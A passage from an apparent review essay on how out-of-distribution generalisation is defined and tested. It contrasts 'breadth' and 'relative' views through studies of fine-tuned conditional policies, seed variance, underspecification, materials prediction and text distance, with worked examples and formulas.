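Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) controlled the alternatives more closely by training them into the model themselves. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, on examples of two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt begins with the label A and refuses when it begins with B. Bob does the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. After this fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

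They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding each correct answer. The model began answering as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training on B alone gave the opposite result.

The training questions also fitted a third rule, "answer correctly under both labels". The original Gemma model had followed that rule, with 65% accuracy under the same test conditions. The network could certainly still represent it, but reinforcement learning did not bring it back. After fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice or as Bob, and reinforcement learning increased the share of whichever received more reward. This favours a reading of "alternative" like Muhlstein's, in which a rule counts in proportion to the probability the learner's history has given it. A rule that a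 network could represent but has almost no tendency to follow may make no practical difference to what it learns.

With both labels weighted equally, the model's breadth fell from 40% to about 32%. A test on label A alone would have shown only the improvement.

Barzdukas and colleagues also worked out the mathematics of a simplified case, in which training changes how often a model follows each of several fixed policies but not the policies themselves. Policy i has the weight

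w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ e^(η_j)

and training adjusts the numbers η at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R)

where r_i is the average reward of policy i on the training tasks and R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the best one eventually lose all their weight. If several policies tie for the best reward, the one that started ahead increases its lead.

Suppose two policies always answer the training questions correctly and start with weights of 30% and 20%, while a useless policy has the other 50%. By the time the useless policy has fallen to about 5%, the other two have about 69% and 26%. The ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 2.7, although the training tasks never gave either an advantage. In this model, when two rules fit the data equally well, training increases the lead of whichever rule the learner favoured beforehand.

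An experiment with years in place of labels gave a similar result. One policy answered questions dated up to 2025 and refused later ones, and another answered up to 2026. Both fit training on 2025 questions perfectly, but the first had been three times as common in the fine-tuning examples. After training on 2025 questions, the model followed the first policy 81% of the time. After further training on 2026 questions, which only the second policy answered, the model followed the second 96% of the time. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, because none of the policies answered them.

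The design also worked with more policies. Barzdukas and colleagues gave the model 20 policies, one for each way of choosing three labels from six. Training on questions labelled A, D and F led the model to the one policy that answered all three. Its accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the others.

These results show that a model can do well in training and still fail completely on identical questions elsewhere. They don't show that ordinary training produces policies as separate as Alice and Bob. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as deliberately artificial. The separation was less clean in one variation, where the policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of a name. A model trained under label B always reasoned in Chinese under B, but under A it sometimes went back to English and occasionally answered correctly.

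### When narrow training has wider effects

Training can also add behaviour that the training data do not cover. Barzdukas and colleagues mention research in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of tasks changed its behaviour much more broadly. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a controlled example with harmless preferences. In one of its three profiles, a respondent's favourite animal is the owl and favourite tree is the acacia. The experiment trains models to express a preference for owls, then checks whether they also name the acacia as their favourite tree, which the training does not target.

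The result depended on an earlier round of training, which the paper calls formation fine-tuning. Models that had only this earlier round, or only the training on the targeted preference, never showed the untargeted preference. Models that had both, in that order, showed it in 25% to 93% of their responses, depending on the model and the profile. This pattern held in all six combinations of two models and three profiles, with 100 responses for each behaviour. Two other language models, acting as judges, gave the same range.

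Training a model to prefer owls fits both "prefer owls and acacias" and "prefer owls and have no particular view about trees". The experiment shows that earlier training influenced which rule the models learned, since the two groups differed only in the earlier round and had the same second round. On the relative view, the models that named the acacia could have learned the other rule, and their earlier training led them to this one, though how reliably it did so varied from case to case.

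There is no correct favourite tree, so on the breadth view, naming the acacia counts as a success or an error only once somebody has chosen a target. The models with both rounds of training are more general if the target is the full profile, but if the target is a model that likes owls and is otherwise unchanged, every mention of the acacia is an error.

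## How should out-of-distribution performance be tested under each view?

Under either view, testers first decide which outputs count as right. A breadth test then measures how many cases the finished solution gets right, while a relative test identifies which rule the learner adopted, out of those that fit the training data, and whether it could have adopted another.

### Two procedures

Both procedures below are reconstructions from what the views require. A tester who holds the breadth view would:

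1. Fix the reference domain and the weights before seeing any results.
2. Draw a random sample of cases according to those weights and work out the right answers.
3. Run the finished system on the sample.
4. Report the accuracy in each region of the domain, such as short and long inputs, as well as the weighted total.

A tester who holds the relative view would:

1. List the rules that fit all the training data, including the intended one.
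2. Find discriminating inputs, on which these rules give different outputs.
3. Run the trained model on those inputs.
4. Train the model again with other random seeds and repeat the test.
5. Report which rule each run followed.

Unlike the breadth procedure, the relative one requires the training data and the means to train the model again.

Researchers already use parts of both approaches. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two common measures, accuracy on datasets designated as OOD and the drop from in-distribution to OOD accuracy. Like the generalisation gap, the drop doesn't show how good either score is. For tasks such as sorting a list, *Tropical Attention* (2025) distinguishes between longer inputs, new numerical values and inputs altered by an adversary. These would be natural regions for a breadth report. The paper describes success on new values as the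 clearest evidence that a model has learned a rule instead of a lookup table.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of *stress test*. A stratified test compares accuracy between subgroups, and a shifted test measures accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as photographs with simulated snow. Both fit the breadth procedure. In a contrastive test, which is closer to the relative procedure, testers change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes. For example, a program that rates how similar two sentences are might rate "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". That would suggest that its rule uses gender, whatever its overall accuracy.

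### Two rules and 1,000 messages

Suppose a company trains a program to mark customers' messages as urgent. The intended rule, A, is "urgent if the customer reports a fault". Every fault report in the training data happens to contain the word "broken", and no other message does, so rule B, "urgent if the message contains 'broken'", fits just as well. In a test of 1,000 new messages, A and B agree on 950. The other 50 are discriminating inputs, such as "The screen went dark" or "Nothing is broken, I just want a second one".

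A program that follows B gets the 950 right and the 50 wrong, so it scores 95% overall and 0% on the discriminating messages. The company then installs the program at a repair desk, where most customers describe faults in other words and 80% of the messages are discriminating. Its accuracy falls to 20%, although the program itself hasn't changed. If q is the share of messages that are discriminating, then for any program that follows B

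accuracy = 1 − q

The table shows what the repair desk manager could have learned beforehand from different reports, assuming that discriminating messages are equally common among short and long messages in the test.

| Type of report | Result | What the manager would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth, total only | 95% right | About 95% right |
| Breadth, by length of message | 95% right at every length | About 95% right, even if customers write longer messages |
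| Breadth, by whether A and B agree | 100% right on 950 messages, 0% on 50 | 20% right, if the manager knows that 80% of messages will be discriminating |
| Relative | Followed B on all 50 messages in every run | Failure wherever B fails, at an unknown rate |

If the 1,000 messages were a random sample, the total has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. That margin accounts only for sampling error, so it would falsely reassure the manager about messages from a different source.

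Reporting by region helps only if the regions separate the cases where the rules give different answers. People who hold the breadth view therefore have a practical reason to consider alternatives, even if they deny that alternatives are relevant to generality. The relative report, by contrast, explains why the program will fail, but the manager still needs the weights to predict how often.

The relative test can require far fewer messages. If A and B are the only possibilities and the program follows one of them consistently, a single discriminating message shows which. However, a random sample of 20 of the 1,000 messages would contain no discriminating message about 35% of the time.

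All this assumes that the program could have learned either rule. Suppose instead that it sees only a form on which customers tick the type of problem, and never the text of a message, so it can't represent B. If A is the only rule in its class that fits the training data, the program gets all 1,000 messages right and will be right every time at the repair desk. The breadth report improves from 95% to 100%. But on the strong version of the relative view, the program didn't generalise, because it had no alternative to A.

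A program that sees only whether a message contains "broken" can represent B but not A, so it will follow B with every seed and fail at the repair desk. Neither program had an alternative, so both get the same verdict under the strong relative view, although one is always right and the other is right 20% of the time. It is still worth testing both on the 50 messages, because testers may be wrong about what a program can represent.

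### Equal test scores, different behaviour

If the company had tested the program only on new messages from the same source as the training data, the test might have contained no discriminating messages. A program that follows A and one that follows B would then get the same score, however many messages the company added.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue for a similar reason that understanding language models requires more than statistical generalisation, meaning low error on fresh text from the training source. A language model gives a probability to every possible text. Its test loss, apart from a part that no model can reduce, is the KL divergence between the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q:

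KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log₂( p(x) / q(x) ), summed over every text x

A text that never occurs has p(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the loss, so the loss doesn't constrain how the model continues a prompt that never occurs.

To demonstrate this, they trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa already breaks the second rule, but a model can still make the numbers equal by adding bb. On prompts that broke the second rule, the trained model made the numbers equal 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds, compared with zero before training. They also trained two other models with an extra signal, based on helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but made the numbers equal at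 very different rates.

Because of the extra signal, the three models did not come from a single training procedure. The comparison therefore shows that test loss can't distinguish them, but not that ordinary training would produce all three. The 43.7% result is better evidence about ordinary training. The loss didn't favour equal numbers on these prompts, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the result to inductive bias.

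The argument also applies to prompts that are merely rare. Suppose one text in a million begins with a certain kind of prompt, and the right continuation has a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%. A model that reverses these probabilities but is otherwise perfect will prefer the wrong continuation every time, yet its loss will rise by only about 2.5 millionths of a bit per text. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For any limit on divergence from the true probabilities, however small, some model within that limit lacks this ability on long enough prompts.

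D'Amour and colleagues had raised a broader version of the problem in 2020, under the name *underspecification*. In their terms, a training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. One of their examples is a simulated epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average length of an infection. If β is 0.3 a day and D is 10 days, the growth rate is 0.2 a day, but it is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Early data fit both pairs of values equally well. In the standard model of an epidemic, however, about 30% of the population has the disease at the peak with the longer infection, and only about 4.5% with the shorter one.

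They found the same problem in neural networks when they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, with different random seeds. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the altered ones.

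But all the copies shared most of the drop. The average fell by 56 points, while a typical copy was only two or three points from that average, so choosing another seed would have made little difference. In the relative view's terms, retraining revealed alternatives, but none of the 50 networks learned a rule nearly as robust as the one people use.

Other tests showed larger differences between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers then measured how strongly each version linked each profession to a gender, and compared this with the share of its workers who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on stereotypes much more than others with nearly the same accuracy.

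Retraining with different seeds can't expose every bad rule. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with *structural* failures, in which the wrong rule does better in training than the intended one. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement that may not have been in the rest of the image, so any well-trained classifier would use it, whatever the seed. The intended rule would fit the training data less well, so it would not count as a consistent alternative.

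For image classifiers, accuracy on data like the training data often rises together with performance under a distribution shift, so some researchers hoped to use the first to predict the second. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) did not find this pattern in tasks such as sorting and graph search.

### Can testers find all the alternatives?

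The weakest step in the relative procedure is listing the rules that fit. The experiment with brackets shows that such a list can be incomplete even for a tiny task. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tested 270 transformers on 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

Some networks followed neither rule. On the new kind of string, they accepted those that began with an opening bracket and rejected the others, yet they classified the familiar kinds almost perfectly. A tester who listed simple rules that fit the training data would have left out this first-symbol rule, because it gets half of the unbalanced training strings wrong. The networks had therefore learned different rules for different kinds of string, and the study suggests that the first-symbol rule was left over from early in training. This happened only in networks with a single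 layer and no weight decay.

A network that looks at the first symbol rejects about 55% of the test strings. Anyone who saw only that score might think the network had half learned the nesting rule, so testers also need to check which strings it rejects.

Testers can also search for alternatives automatically. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains many models under constraints that make them rely on different features while fitting the data equally well. It uses the number of models found to measure how far from unique a solution is. This search can uncover rules that nobody had thought of, but because it looks for features that standard training misses, it may also find rules that the learner would never have learned without the constraints.

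A network's internal components may also help predict how it will handle new strings. In the bracket experiment, some networks had components that tracked how deeply each bracket was nested. The researchers could detect these components using familiar strings, and their presence predicted that a network would usually apply the nesting rule to new ones. But disabling some of these components made the network follow the nesting rule *more* closely, so a component's presence was not a reliable guide to what it did. The researchers also needed the results on discriminating strings to find out that the components predicted which rule a network would follow.

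The final steps, retraining and comparing the runs, take a lot of compute for large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for this reason, and uses three seeds itself. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, bringing the total to ten runs per size. Their largest model has 410 million parameters, and the Qwen model from the experiments with language tags has more than 500 times as many.

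A few runs may not be enough to find a rule that training produces only occasionally. If n runs all follow rule A, testers can be 95% confident only that the share of runs that would follow some other rule is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a rule appears in none of the runs tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on how often it occurs is 63% for three runs, 26% for ten and 6% for fifty. Ten runs could therefore miss a rule that occurs in a quarter of all runs.

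Testers also have to compare the runs item by item. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned versions of a model that both score 60% but make the same prediction on only 20% of the items. This is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy, because both must be right on at least 20% of the items.

Sampling several answers from one trained model takes less compute than retraining, but it doesn't test the same thing. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on descriptions that left open what a program should do. With more samples, up to 25 per task, the models found the intended interpretation more often. For a large share of the tasks, though, all the samples followed a single interpretation. A tester might wrongly conclude from such agreement that the description allowed only one interpretation.

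### What counts as out-of-distribution?

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) defines its subject as every generalisation problem in which the test data do not come from the same process as the training data. The definition covers anything from a new camera to a new language and doesn't indicate how hard a test will be.

What counts as out-of-distribution also changes as training sets grow. The pixelated photographs in the 2020 study came from a collection called ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that the huge collections of web images now used for training already contain many of the same distortions, such as blur. They therefore designed six new distortions to be unfamiliar even to models trained on such collections. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on them, which suggests that recent progress does not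 come only from having seen the test distortions before.

Familiarity mattered a great deal for drawings and paintings. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, recognises objects in sketches well, and researchers had often taken this as evidence of OOD generalisation. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained a classifier to separate photographs from *renditions*, such as sketches and paintings. They used it to build training sets with known contents, then trained new CLIP models on 57 million images each.

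| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

An earlier study removed only near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that the training set contained at least 11 million renditions even after this removal. They tested training sets of up to 57 million images, and expect their result to hold for larger ones because it was stable from 4 million images upwards.

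Suppose a model trained on random web images is tested on sketches, and its training data turns out to have included sketches. On the breadth view, the model is still as general over sketches as its score indicates, however many it saw in training. The score is only weaker evidence that the model will handle other unfamiliar styles. On the relative view, the discovery changes what the test measures. Training on sketches had already penalised rules that work for photographs and fail for sketches, so a good score is no longer evidence that the model avoided such rules without help.

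Scientists who use machine learning to predict the properties of materials have the same problem. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, created more than 700 tests by leaving one group of materials out of the training data, for example everything that contains magnesium. Surprisingly, even simple models did well on most of them. When the researchers left out one element at a time from a large database, their best model had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.)

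To explain this, they distinguish two meanings of OOD. A test is *statistically* OOD if some attribute of its materials, such as the elements present, is distributed differently than in the training data. It is *representationally* OOD if its materials also lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's internal description of materials. They projected those descriptions onto a plane and measured how densely the training data surrounded each test material.

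All the tests were statistically OOD, but in most of them, most of the materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. An earlier study had described it as an emergent ability of large models that they could train on simpler materials and succeed on ones with five or more elements. Li and colleagues found that 92% of those more complex materials lay within the range of the training data. When they left materials containing oxygen out of the training data, 87% of the test materials lay outside the range, and predictions for those had an R² close to zero. More training data didn't necessarily help in such cases. In one database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million structures without hydrogen made the error on structures with hydrogen five times as large.

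Whether a test is OOD in the representational sense depends on the model. Most models in the study received each element as a set of attributes, such as its position in the periodic table, so a missing element could lie between familiar ones. A language model received elements as separate symbols, much as the addition networks received their numbers, and it did worst in most of the tests that left out an element. The method is imperfect because a model can still make a large error on a material in a well-covered region.

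Later work on materials has not settled what counts as out-of-distribution. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) separates tests on new kinds of structure from tests on familiar structures whose property values lie beyond the training range. It adds that the large general-purpose databases cannot be grouped by structure in a principled way.

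In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) divided materials into two groups in 15 different ways, such as oxides and everything else, and labelled the smaller group OOD. The error was higher on the OOD group in only 153 of 264 combinations of task, network and division. They also tested 15 automatic detectors of OOD materials, and the best averaged 0.531 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even classifiers trained on the labels averaged only about 0.54, and Yu and colleagues conclude that some networks' internal descriptions don't preserve the difference between the groups. Another possible explanation, in line with Li and colleagues' results, is that some of the groups don't differ in ways that matter for the prediction.

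### How far apart are two pieces of text?

With text, even the idea of a range is unclear. "Waht is 7 + 5?" differs from "What is 7 + 5?" by two swapped letters. A Welsh translation shares few letters with the original but has the same meaning. Which is further from the original depends on whether we compare spelling or meaning.

Researchers apply the label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to very different changes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) counts a 128-word passage as OOD when the in-distribution passages have 10 to 64 words. It also counts a multiple-choice question with an extra option that reads "The correct answer is A". The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions changes in language, subject area, task and word meaning, as when slang turns a negative word into praise.

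A cleaner approach is to control the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly OOD data is hard to define for models trained on huge amounts of text, so it starts with a collection of simple generated stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. It then puts one typo in each of a chosen percentage of the words. For a model trained only on the original stories, the misspelled ones are OOD, and the percentage of misspelled words sets the size of the shift. This method doesn't help with testing a commercial model that has probably seen every common typo.

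Others use indirect measures of distance. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), which studies programs that detect AI-written text, treats two language models as close if their outputs are hard to tell apart. In one experiment, this measure correlated at 0.755 with how well a detector trained on one model worked on the other. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) proposes a score for whether a text fits a particular model's own distribution, and finds that a small number of unusual words largely determine the result. But measures based on a model's own probabilities can become circular. If a text counts as OOD because the model gives it a low probability, then the model predicts OOD text badly by definition.

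The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, proposes treating OOD as a matter of degree instead of a fixed label. Both procedures could use this approach. A breadth report could show accuracy at increasing distances from the training distribution, and a relative report could show where the rules begin to diverge. But testers would have to choose a measure of distance, and there are several for text.

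Test conditions can shift as well as inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the prompt, the format and the scoring rule as parts of the test distribution for a language model. A model that answers "twelve" may be right under one scoring rule and wrong under another that accepts only "12". GPT-6 Astra got two different ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same games because the software around the model was different. Testers who hold the breadth view therefore need to include these conditions when they fix the reference domain.

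### Who knows the weights?

The main weakness of the breadth procedure is that nobody knows the deployment weights in advance. The company could record messages at the repair desk for a month, but customers may write differently once they learn what the program responds to. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this feedback in language models, whose users adapt their prompts to the outputs. shash42 adds that people give models new kinds of problems as soon as they can handle the old ones. In both cases, the weights depend partly on the system under test.

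Testers can still offer a guarantee if they know a limit on how much the weights will change. If no case is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test, then

deployment error ≤ c × test error

If a program has a test error of 5% and no case becomes more than twice as common, it will be wrong at most 10% of the time. At the repair desk, discriminating messages rose from 5% of the total to 80%, so c was 16 and the limit was 80%, which matched the actual error.

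Somebody still has to justify the value of c, which can be as hard as estimating the weights. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of cases that had some weight in the test. If all 1,000 test messages were in English, the guarantee sets no limit on the error for messages in Welsh.
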